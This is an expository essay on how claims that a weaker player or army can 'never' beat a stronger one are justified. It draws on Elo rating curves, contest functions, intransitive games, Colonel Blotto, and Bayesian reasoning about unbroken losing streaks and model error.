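# Can a much weaker agent ever defeat a stronger opponent? How claims of "never" are justified and how they have fared

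## What the claim that a weaker agent can never win says

In chess, sport, war and, lately, debates about artificial intelligence, people often claim that one side is so much stronger than another that the weaker side could never win. This is a claim about probability, though people seldom give a number. It also depends on a measure of strength, meaning how well an agent tends to do in a stated kind of contest, and on the strength gap, the difference in strength between the two opponents. An upset is a win by the side with the lower rating or the side that people expected to lose. Evidence on how often upsets happen comes from mathematics, experiments with game programs, the history of sport and war, and forecasters' track records, but it doesn't all bear on the same question because "never" has several meanings.

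Few chess players would dispute the claim that an ordinary club member could never beat the best chess program, but it is less clear what the claim means. Stockfish, a free program that regularly tops the engine championships, can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

### The readings of "never"

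Taken literally, "never" means that the club player's probability of winning is exactly zero. That would be right in some games. A player who makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) cannot lose, so nobody has any chance of beating one. But Stockfish does make mistakes. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19 lost some game pairs to version 18, though it won more than three times as many. In a game pair, the two programs play the same opening twice and swap sides. A perfect player could not lose a pair, because it would score at least what the opening is worth to White when playing White, and at least the remainder when playing Black. If there is a sequence of legal moves that would punish Stockfish's mistakes, someone moving at random could hit on it. With about 30 legal moves each turn, the chance of picking one particular sequence of 60 moves is roughly one in 10^89, which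 is still above zero.

Most speakers probably mean, more loosely, that the weaker agent's chance of winning a single game is too small to matter. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number fitted to past results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score (average points per game, with a draw as half a point). The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates programs against one another, rates Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how long the games last. A club player rated 1200 is about 2,400 points weaker and, by the standard formula, would score roughly one point per million games. That estimate may be unreliable, because the Stockfish developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. They add that placing the program on the human scale has become almost impossible, since a human would first need at least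 a handful of draws and wins against it.

A negligible chance of winning one game may not be negligible over many games. In *Beat stockfish*, a discussion on the chess.com forum, Minceraft_7474 asked whether anyone would win if every person on earth played Stockfish once, without help. Replies included "maybe" and "no way". The answer depends on numbers that nobody in the discussion had. If the weaker side has a chance p of winning each game, and the games are independent, the chance of at least one win in n games is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, a million games give a 63% chance of at least one win, and eight billion games would produce about 8,000 wins. To keep the chance of any win in eight billion games below 1%, p would have to be under about one in 800 billion. That is a far stronger claim than the one about the club player's next game, but people use "never" for both.

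Some people mean instead that no winning strategy exists. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, with a reply to every position the opponent could bring about, and a winning strategy is one that beats every possible opponent. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) restates the classic result for chess: either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw. It extends the result to every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. Whether a winning strategy exists depends only on the game, not on who is playing. If White has one, the club player has one too whenever he plays White. If neither side has one, Stockfish has none either, yet it still wins nearly all its games against people. So the absence of a winning strategy does not show that the weaker player cannot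 win, because beating a fallible opponent takes only one line of play that this opponent fails to answer.

A winning strategy might also exist without the weaker side being able to find it. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) points out that the theorem proves that winning or non-losing strategies exist but gives no method for finding them. According to the Stockfish developers, a program that examined every possible move would get stuck at a depth of about eight to ten half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish goes deeper by discarding more than 90% of the moves, so it sometimes overlooks short checkmates. The stronger side, then, has not found perfect play either. What a player can find also depends on time, memory and help. A club player with a second copy of Stockfish on his phone would find excellent moves, which is presumably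 why the forum question ruled out assistance.

On the most demanding reading, the weaker side can never win even if it has time to improve. This is a forecast about how fast both sides will improve, because the stronger side may get better too. Stockfish's rating for short games in the Computer Chess Index rose from 3083 for the February 2018 version to 3553 for the January 2026 version, and the developers report a gain of up to 44 points for the next version. A club player who gained 400 points over the same eight years, which is a lot for an adult, would have fallen further behind. He would have gained ground on an unchanged copy of the 2018 version, and he could also have spent the eight years looking for its flaws.

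### Weaker by what measure, and what counts as defeat

"Weaker" can refer to skill, resources or past results. Skill is how well an agent chooses when both sides have the same resources, such as pieces on the board, thinking time, soldiers, money or computing power. Past results reflect both skill and resources, and a rating summarises them. The three often agree, but they stop agreeing when the more skilful player accepts a handicap, a disadvantage imposed at the start. If the chess program Stockfish plays without its queen, it is still the more skilful player, but it has fewer resources, and its rating no longer applies because it was earned in games with equal pieces. Even when the sides are equal, a rating difference holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, because it changes with the time limit, the variant of chess and the choice of openings.

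*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, is about whether one number can describe strength at all. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman tells him that this would require a rating of about 2330, since the master must have at least 2400. Humman replies that no single number can rank players, because they differ in style and each is stronger in some places and weaker in others. She answers that a rating can work without describing how a player thinks, because chess results are mostly transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C. This is a fact about chess results that could have been otherwise. Some contests are intransitive: A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In those contests,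 a player is "weaker" only relative to a particular opponent.

"Defeat" is also a loose word. It may mean winning outright, drawing, surviving, or making the opponent give up because continuing is no longer worth it. Chess rules distinguish a win from a draw and give no points for survival, but in a war, a side may get everything it fought for just by surviving.

A club player who plays Stockfish once, with equal pieces and no help, will almost certainly not win. Changing these terms one at a time gives different answers.

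| What changes | The new question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of "never" | Will anybody win if all eight billion people play once? | About 8,000 wins if each has a chance of one in a million; probably none at one in a trillion |
| The measure of strength | Stockfish starts without its queen, and "weaker" means having fewer pieces. Can the weaker side win? | Yes, the program can still beat a beginner |
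| The contest | The two play noughts and crosses. Can the program win? | No, if the player knows the game; every round is a draw |
| The meaning of defeat | Can the player still be in the game after ten moves? | Nearly always |

### How sure is "never"?

A claim of "never" is testable if the speaker attaches a probability to it. A speaker is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen, so about 1% of the events they give a 1% chance should occur. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty*, being 99% sure means expecting one error in 100 equally confident statements, 99.99% means one in 10,000, and 99.9999% means one in a million. He adds that making a million statements would take about a year at one every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day.

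These three levels look almost alike as probabilities but differ widely as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, P/(1 − P), so 99% is 99 to 1, 99.99% is 9,999 to 1 and 99.9999% is 999,999 to 1. Odds are also easy to update on new evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of a bell that rings 20% of the time when a die shows a one and 10% of the time otherwise. The odds of a one start at 1 to 5, and hearing the bell doubles them to 2 to 5, which is a probability of 2/7, or about 29%. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100, and going on to 99.9999% takes another factor of about 100. Reaching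 a probability of exactly 1 would take an infinite likelihood ratio.

Evidence of that strength can be slow to collect. A string of losses will show fairly soon that the weaker side seldom wins, but it will take much longer to show that that side's chance of winning is one in a million. Suppose a player's chance of beating a program is either one in a hundred or one in a million per game. About 460 losses in a row shift the odds by a factor of 100 towards the smaller figure. If the choice is between one in ten thousand and one in a million, the same shift takes about 46,500 losses.

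A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. According to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, by 2016 no human had won a single game against a top program in almost a decade. The club player's chances are, if anything, worse, since the humans with the best hopes of winning were far better than he is. But how strongly a base rate of zero supports "never" depends on how many games it is based on and whether the next contest resembles them.

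Where past cases run out, people rely on an argument or a model, and then the argument itself may be mistaken. This possibility is model error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write it as a formula, with X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A calculation gives only the first of these terms, P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. A proof that something is "completely impossible" sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't change the second term. *Confidence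 levels inside and outside an argument* describes someone who stated absurdly extreme odds against evolution. Making one statement in every Planck interval (the smallest unit of time in common use in physics) since the Big Bang, without a single error, would justify odds of only about one in 10^61, and this person had claimed more extreme odds than that.

Epistemic humility means allowing for such errors when stating one's confidence, not moving every estimate towards fifty-fifty. Ord and his co-authors note that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but can dominate very small ones. Mr Humman's 40% was not humble, since he declined to bet on his own victory when the young woman offered him three-to-one odds, even though by his own estimate a $100 stake would have earned an average profit of $60.

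### Who makes the claim, and what errors cost

Chess players make such claims in conversation and lose little if they are wrong. Bookmakers make them through the odds they set, and one who offers 1,000 to 1 on an outsider with a one in a hundred chance of winning will pay out about ten pounds for every pound he takes. Strategists have more at stake. A general who is sure that a weaker enemy can never win may leave a garrison undermanned, and a government that is sure its own weaker side can never win may surrender in a war it could have survived. Some writers on advanced AI hold that humans could never beat a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

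The opposite mistake is to bet everything on a hopeless chance. If an attempt costs $1 and success brings in $1,000, it is profitable on average if the chance of success is above one in a thousand. People will say "never" about both a one in a hundred chance and a one in a million chance, although the attempt is worth making only in the first case.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a serious possible harm should be taken seriously even when its probability is low and uncertain. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 after Roger Boisjoly and other engineers, who had no large statistical trials to draw on, warned against the launch. The essay argues that decisions about risk often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also an option. It also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities count,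 anyone can rule out almost any action by describing a big enough disaster. The essay sets this objection aside for AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

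## What mathematical models of contests predict

When two opponents have played each other many times, their record shows how often the weaker one wins. When they have met rarely or never, people use a mathematical model to estimate the weaker one's chance from the gap in strength. The best-known model is the formula behind chess ratings, and economists use a similar formula for contests over money or territory. Both formulas give the weaker side some chance however large the gap, but this follows from their mathematical form, and there are too few games at the largest gaps to check it. In game theory models, the rules can matter more than the gap, and the weaker side's chance can be exactly zero or exactly one half.

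### The Elo formula and its tail

If D is the rating gap, the formula in general use today gives the weaker player an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

*The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* (Levanzov, 2026) explains the Elo formula as a rule for sharing points. Players with ratings R1 and R2 should divide the points in the ratio 10^(R1/400) to 10^(R2/400), so every extra 400 rating points between them multiplies the ratio by ten. Players with equal ratings therefore expect half a point each per game, while a player rated 400 below the opponent expects 1/11 of a point, or about 9%. The formula is a case of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, which gives every player a positive strength s and sets A's chance of beating B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). For chess ratings, s is 10^(R/400).

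*Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, derives the same ratio from a duel between a pitcher and a batter. On each delivery, each player does either well or badly, and the duel continues until one does well and the other badly. The pitcher's odds of winning are his odds of doing well on a single delivery divided by the batter's. If the pitcher does well nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1) and the batter half the time (1 to 1), the batter wins one duel in ten.

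Elo (1978), who invented the rating system, instead assumed in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that a player's performance varies from game to game around a personal average. He assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points, so about two-thirds of performances fall within 200 points of the average. The player who performs better in a game wins. The stronger player's performance minus the weaker player's also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The weaker player's chance of winning is the area under that curve below zero.

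Berg shows in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that changing only the assumed distribution of performances turns this picture into the modern formula. If performances follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the weaker player's chance is exactly 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

| Rating gap | Weaker side's score, logistic curve | Weaker side's score, normal curve | Logistic figure divided by normal figure |
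|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.2 |
| 735 | 1.4% | 0.47% | 3 |
| 1000 | 0.32% | 0.020% | 15 |
| 2000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 8 in 10 trillion | 13 million |

At a gap of 200 points, both curves give the weaker side a 24.0% chance, and at 400 they are still close. At 2,000 they differ by a factor of about ten million. On the logistic curve, each further 400 points divides the weaker side's odds by ten. On the normal curve, the divisor grows with the gap. Going from 400 to 800 points divides the weaker side's chance by about 34, the next 400 points divide it by about 210, the next by 1,400 and the next by 10,000.

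The choice of curve matters a lot to a player who hopes to win just once. Suppose the rating gap is 1,000 points and no games are drawn, so that the expected score is also the probability of winning. For an even chance of at least one win, the weaker player needs about 220 games on the logistic curve and about 3,400 on the normal curve. In real chess he would probably need more, because part of his score would come from draws. The University at Buffalo notes suggest that an International Master facing the world's best player should expect about one draw in ten games and no wins, which is a score of 5%.

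Games between players of similar strength cannot show whether the normal or the logistic curve is right, because the two give nearly the same forecasts. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points above Boris Spassky's, and Elo calculated that Fischer should score 13.4 points in the 20 games they played. He scored 12.5, well within ordinary variation. The logistic formula gives a forecast within a tenth of a point of Elo's. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player would have to lose about 1,560 games in a row to shift the odds by a factor of 100 towards the normal curve, and at 2,000 points, about 460,000.

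Some evidence supports the logistic curve. According to Levanzov, later measurements showed that chess performances do not follow the normal distribution and that the logistic fits their differences better. Elo noted that large errors in long series of scientific measurements occur more often than the normal curve allows, and he found that individual bowling scores fit a distribution with higher tails. But a better fit at rating gaps of a few hundred points does not establish the score at a gap of 2,000, where the prediction depends on which curve is chosen. Levanzov thinks the formula loses predictive power beyond about 400 points.

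The World Chess Federation (FIDE) rounds the weaker side's expected score to zero when the rating gap is large enough. In its 2023 rating regulations, that score is .08 at gaps of 392 to 411 points, .01 at 620 to 735 and .00 above 735. These are Elo's old figures from the normal curve, since the logistic curve would give .09 at 400. The cut-off at 735 is partly the result of an approximation. According to the University at Buffalo notes, Elo replaced √2 with 10/7, which makes the standard deviation about 286 points. On that curve, the weaker side's score drops below .005, and so rounds to .00, at about 736 points. The logistic curve would not reach .005 until about 920.

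FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the rating tables and rules out extrapolating the tables to a third decimal. The expected score of zero that the tables give a much lower-rated player is therefore a convention for calculating ratings, not a forecast. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that a 750-point favourite at the top level now has an official expected score of exactly 100%, although players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000.

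Ratings also leave out some upsets, because FIDE does not count forfeited games. Suppose a grandmaster oversleeps and forfeits once in every 10,000 rounds. For a beginner rated 2,000 points lower, the chance of getting the point this way is ten times the figure from the logistic curve and about 130 million times the figure from the normal curve. Neither curve allows for forfeits, which are a small example of model error.

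A gap of 2,000 points is also rarely measured directly. Beginners play club players, club players play masters, masters play grandmasters, and the rating system adds up the steps. On the logistic curve, a step of 200 points means odds of about 3.16 to 1, and ten such steps multiply to 100,000 to 1. But odds need not multiply this way. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo scores fail to capture the order of strength even in some elementary games where that order is consistent. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A also beats C 60% of the time. The order is clear, but multiplying the odds predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. In a game like this, a player ranked far below the top would do much better against the top players than the sum of the steps suggests.

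### How decisive strength is

Ratings are of little use for two companies or two armies that have never met. Economists often start from resources instead. In the contest function associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, a side that commits resources x against an opponent's y wins with probability

p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

The exponent m describes how decisive resources are. If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever their resources. As m grows without limit, the chance that the side with more resources wins approaches 100%. The table gives the weaker side's chance for some values in between.

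| Stronger side's advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 to 1 | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |

A side outnumbered 10 to 1 wins about one contest in eleven if m is 1 and about one in a thousand if m is 3. A side outnumbered 2 to 1 in a very decisive contest (m = 3) wins 11% of the time, hardly more than the 9% for a side outnumbered 10 to 1 in a less decisive one (m = 1). A forecast therefore requires knowing both the size of the gap and how decisive the contest is.

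This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with strength equal to resources raised to the power m. A 10 to 1 advantage in resources corresponds to 400 Elo points if m is 1 and to 1,200 if m is 3. A high m might arise when a contest is made up of many small exchanges. Suppose the stronger side wins each exchange with odds of 10 to 1. The weaker side's odds of winning the contest are 1 to 10 if a single exchange decides it, but 1 to 1,000 if it continues until one side leads by three exchanges. Longer contests favour the stronger side because one lucky exchange does not decide them.

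The formula also shows how much people assume when they say that a side with a tenth of the resources could never win. If "never" means less than one chance in a million, m must be at least 6. That may be true of some contests, but the 10 to 1 ratio alone does not show it. Estimating m from the results of similar contests has the same problem as the chess curves, because contests between roughly equal sides reveal little about very unequal ones. For any finite m, the formula also gives a side with any resources left a chance above zero, so using it rules out a literal "never" before any evidence is considered.

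### Whether the weaker side can find a win

Unlike the formulas above, game theory describes how a weaker player might win, but as chess showed, a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In some other contests, the weaker side can easily find a line of play that makes its opponent's skill irrelevant.

Noughts and crosses is the simplest example of a game with a ceiling on skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of distinct strategies for this game above 10^567. Yet a child can reach the ceiling by learning one that never loses, which involves completing a line when possible, blocking the opponent's line otherwise, and remembering how to answer a few openings that threaten two lines at once.

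Chess allows much larger gaps in strength. The University at Buffalo notes measure a game's depth in steps, each a gap at which the stronger player scores about 75%. They count 11 steps between an adult beginner and the human world champion, with computers about four steps higher. The possible strength gap depends on the game as well as the players, so even an enormous difference in general ability may produce no difference in results if the game is shallow.

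In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment; one wins if the faces match and the other wins if they differ. A weaker player who chooses by a fair toss wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, without having to learn anything, because the opponent can only guess the result. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the general version of this defence. If both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, the right random mixture of strategies guarantees at least a tie on average. That mixture is very hard to work out in most games, but in matching pennies it is a fair coin toss. The guarantee holds only if the opponent cannot see or predict the toss. People who try to choose at random without a coin tend to fall into patterns, which a clever opponent can learn.

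A third way for a weaker player to win is to memorise a winning game. If a chess program always gives the same reply in the same position and has ever lost, a novice can beat it by copying the winner's moves. The novice needs a record of the game and a good memory, but no understanding of chess. His rating would not predict this result, because it describes how he plays when he chooses his own moves. The method fails as soon as the program varies its replies. A more robust version is an exploit, a line of play that uses a specific flaw in one opponent and keeps working when the details change. Amateurs have beaten very strong Go programs this way.

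Without a record to copy, finding a winning line can be hopeless. Random moves have a chance above zero, as with the 60-move line against Stockfish, but the chance of playing one given 40-move win is only about 1 in 10^59, assuming the opponent always replies as the line requires. Even with a billion such games every second since the Big Bang, the odds would be roughly 1 in 3 × 10^32. The chance of winning by any line is higher because there would be many winning lines, but nobody knows how many. The Elo curves give far higher chances, but for people who are trying to play well.

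The relay trick avoids the search. A novice plays two masters at once, with Black on the first board and White on the second. He waits for the first master's opening move and plays it himself on the second board. When the second master replies, he plays that reply on the first board, and he continues this way until the end, so the two masters are playing each other. If one of them wins, the novice wins one game and loses the other; if they draw, he draws both. Either way, he scores one point from two games. If he is rated 1200 and they are rated 2400, the logistic formula predicts that he would score about one point from a thousand games.

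The trick works because the formula assumes that a player's moves come from his own skill, but this novice is copying his opponents' moves. He can never win both games, though, and he needs two strong opponents who play at the same time, on opposite sides of the board, and don't notice what he is doing.

### Contests in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The models so far treat strength as a single number. Yudkowsky's Mr Humman complained that no such number can rank chess players, and he would have been right about some other contests. If three rock-paper-scissors players always show rock, paper and scissors respectively, they will have the same overall record and therefore equal ratings. The Elo formula then predicts an even contest between rock and paper, but paper wins every round.

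Most games mix this pattern with ordinary differences in strength. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and only the difference between ratings matters. In the cyclic part, each player's advantages over some opponents exactly balance their disadvantages against others.

Suppose that, in rating points, A is a 400-point favourite over B, B is a 400-point favourite over C, and C is a 100-point favourite over A. Averaging each player's advantages over all three players, counting zero against themselves, gives A a rating of +100, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −100. These ratings are the transitive part, and they make A a 200-point favourite over C, so C would be expected to score 24%. But C, the weaker player by rating, usually wins, scoring 64%, because the cyclic part adds 300 points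 to the first player in each of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A.

The choice of opponents can increase the error. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that near-copies of one agent can distort the Elo ratings of all the other agents.

If many copies of B join the group, the ratings of A and C move towards +400 and −400, because nearly all their games are against B. The formula then predicts that C will score about 1% against A, but C still scores 64%.

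Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and the war video game StarCraft, where most of the enemy's preparations are hidden. A player who has to commit before seeing the opponent's choice cannot prepare for everything. In chess, both players see the whole board and can answer each threat as it appears, which leaves less room for one style to defeat another.

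Cycles also depend on the level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go. They built about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by running search programs at different depths and with different random choices, and added some that tried to lose. They compared the agents, sorted them into levels and counted how many styles were needed at each level to avoid being beaten. The number was small among the worst agents, largest in the middle and small again near the top. They compare this shape to a spinning top, with strength as the height and intransitivity as the width.

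"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that cycles at middling skill levels can be extremely long. Go contains one with at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. The strategies in the proof use their early moves to signal an identity number, read the opponent's number, and then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. No person would play like that, so the proof shows what the rules of Go permit but is weak evidence about actual players.

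*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the spinning-top shape in human chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most intransitivity at middling ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), earlier research found that the Bradley–Terry model was a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs.

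The spinning top model suggests that a weak player is unlikely to beat a very strong one. Differences in style matter most between players of similar, middling strength, and they matter less as the opponent gets better. But the experiments cover only the agents the researchers built. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen rock and paper but never scissors would conclude that rock was worse. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, so strength against the usual opponents does not rule out a weakness against an unusual one.

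### Colonel Blotto and unequal armies

Colonel Blotto, a game the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, does not fit the spinning top. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the number of styles a player needs keeps growing as the level of play rises.

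No plan is best. Suppose each side has nine soldiers to divide among three fields, and whoever takes two fields wins. The plan (5, 3, 1) beats (3, 1, 5) on the first two fields, (3, 1, 5) beats (1, 5, 3) on the first and third, and (1, 5, 3) beats (5, 3, 1) on the second and third. A commander will lose if his opponent learns his plan, so he has to choose at random.

In 2006, Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal armies, assuming that each commander tries to win as many fields as possible and can split troops into any fractions. Let r be the weaker army's size as a fraction of the stronger one's, and n the number of fields. If n is at least 3 and r is at least 2/n, the weaker side wins an average of r/2 of the fields when both sides play optimally. Equal armies therefore average half the fields each, and an army half the size of its opponent averages a quarter. If r is below 1/n, the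 stronger side can put more troops on every field than the weaker side has in total, so the weaker side wins nothing.

An army half the size of its opponent can win a quarter of the fields on average and still have no chance of winning the war, if victory requires a majority of the fields. Suppose 100 troops face 50 across five fields. Roberson's formula gives the weaker side an average of 1.25 fields, but a majority is three. If the stronger commander sends 20 troops to each field, the weaker commander needs more than 60 troops to take three of them. With 50, he can take two fields by sending 25 to each, but his chance of winning a majority is zero however he divides his army.

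The even spread would be a poor plan if every field counted, because it lets the weaker side take 40% of the fields instead of 25%. The two versions have the same armies and differ only in the definition of victory.

With 70 troops, the weaker side has a chance of winning whatever the stronger side does. However the stronger commander divides his 100 troops, at least one set of three fields will hold 60 or fewer in total. If the weaker commander picks three fields at random, he has at least a one in ten chance of choosing such a set. If he then splits his 70 troops among them at random, with every division equally likely, he outnumbers the enemy on all three at least one time in 49. His chance of winning is therefore at least one in 490, and a better way of randomizing may raise it considerably.

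The army of 50 has zero chance of winning only if the stronger commander also distributes his troops well. If he puts 60 on one field and 10 on each of the other four, the weaker side can send 12 or 13 to each of those four and win the war.

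## How much confidence a "never" can bear

In Colonel Blotto, an army of 50 cannot win most of five battlefields against 100 troops spread evenly. This "never" is reliable because it follows from the rules of the game and the stronger side's plan. A claim that a real player or army can never win also depends on whether the rules hold, whether the stronger side plays as expected and whether the speaker has reasoned correctly. A long run of losses is weaker evidence for such a claim than most people would guess. After 100 losses in a row, the record supports putting the weaker side's chance of winning at about 1%, not one in a million. Much smaller figures need an explanation of why the weaker side loses, and the chance that the explanation is wrong may matter more than the figure it produces.

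### Why the probability should not be zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except statements of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it reads

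P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the updated probability is also zero, whatever the evidence. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gave it no probability would have to remain unmoved when astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. Similarly, someone who gave zero probability to the claim that a club player can beat Stockfish would have to attribute even ten supervised wins to cheating or a faulty computer. *Infinite Certainty* quotes Rafal Smigrodski making the same complaint about a probability of 1. He says that once he assigns it, he can never undo it, and that he doesn't like the idea of being unable to change his mind.

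*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* makes the same point on a logarithmic scale, measuring probability in decibels as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20 decibels, but a probability of zero is at minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can reach.

This scale also shows that a win can be much stronger evidence than a loss. Suppose again that a player's chance of winning a game is either one in a hundred or one in a million. Each loss adds 0.04 decibels of evidence for one in a million, while each win adds 40 decibels for one in a hundred. One win therefore cancels about 900 losses, unless the observer had ruled out one in a hundred from the start.

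Some readers of "Infinite Certainty" objected that a few claims do deserve a probability of 1, such as the law that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true, which probability theory itself presupposes. Yudkowsky would not assign a probability of 1 even to 2 + 2 = 4, because he could be misremembering all his evidence for it. The dispute hardly affects contests, since claims about real opponents are not truths of logic. One can prove that nobody can beat a noughts and crosses player who makes no mistakes, but not that a particular player will make none.

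### What an unbroken run of losses supports

Suppose the weaker player has lost all n games so far. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives his chance of winning the next one. It assumes that he has the same chance p in every game, that the games are independent, and that before the first game every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible.

The rule follows from a picture of balls on a table. Someone throws a ball at random, and its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, stands for p. Each game is another random ball, and the player wins if it lands to the left of the first one, which happens with probability p. After n losses, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. To win the next game, the next ball has to land to the left of all of them. It is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance is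 1/(n + 2). Calculus gives the same result, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

After 100 losses, the player's chance in the next game is 1/102, or just under 1%.

A second method, the rule of three, gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. The bound is the largest chance of winning, p, that would still produce n straight losses at least 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 losses the bound is about 3%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because repeated use of the method gives a bound above the true chance at least 95% of the time. The rule also assumes independent games with a constant chance of winning, but it doesn't need Laplace's assumption about which values of p were plausible beforehand.

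| Losses in a row | Rule of succession: chance of winning the next game | Rule of three: upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 3 million | 1 in a million |

Someone would need to see about three million losses without a win to claim, on experience alone, that the weaker side's chance is below one in a million. At one game a day, that would take more than 8,000 years.

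Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, which made the odds 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what causes day and night. Understanding the causes matters in contests too. Before the first game, the rule gives the weaker player an even chance, which is far too generous to a club player facing Stockfish. Suppose an observer has a reason to think that p, the club player's chance of winning each game, may be only one in a million. The observer gives that value a 50% probability and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. After 100 losses, the observer should put the player's chance in the next game at about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than Laplace's rule does, because the losses also support the observer's initial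 reason for thinking the chance was tiny.

The other assumptions can fail too. If a program always gives the same reply in the same position, a player who loses 100 times by repeating the same 30 moves has no more evidence than one loss would give. If the player is learning, his chance of winning is higher in game 101 than it was in game 1. Even when the games are separate and the players different, a losing streak may end. In American men's college basketball, the lowest seeds lost 135 first-round games to top seeds before one of them won in 2018.

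### When the argument itself may be wrong

An explanation can support a much smaller probability than a run of losses can, but it may contain a mistake. Take a model that puts the weaker side's chance at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the weaker side has a 5% chance of winning if it is. The formula from Ord and colleagues, P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A), then gives

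P(upset) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Only about one part in 500 of this total comes from the model's own figure. If the model had given one in a trillion, the answer would still be 1 in 2,000. And if the upset did happen, the odds would be about 500 to 1 that the model was wrong, as against a sound model and a one-in-a-million stroke of luck. To bring the total down to one in a million while keeping the 5%, the chance of a faulty model would have to be less than one in 50,000.

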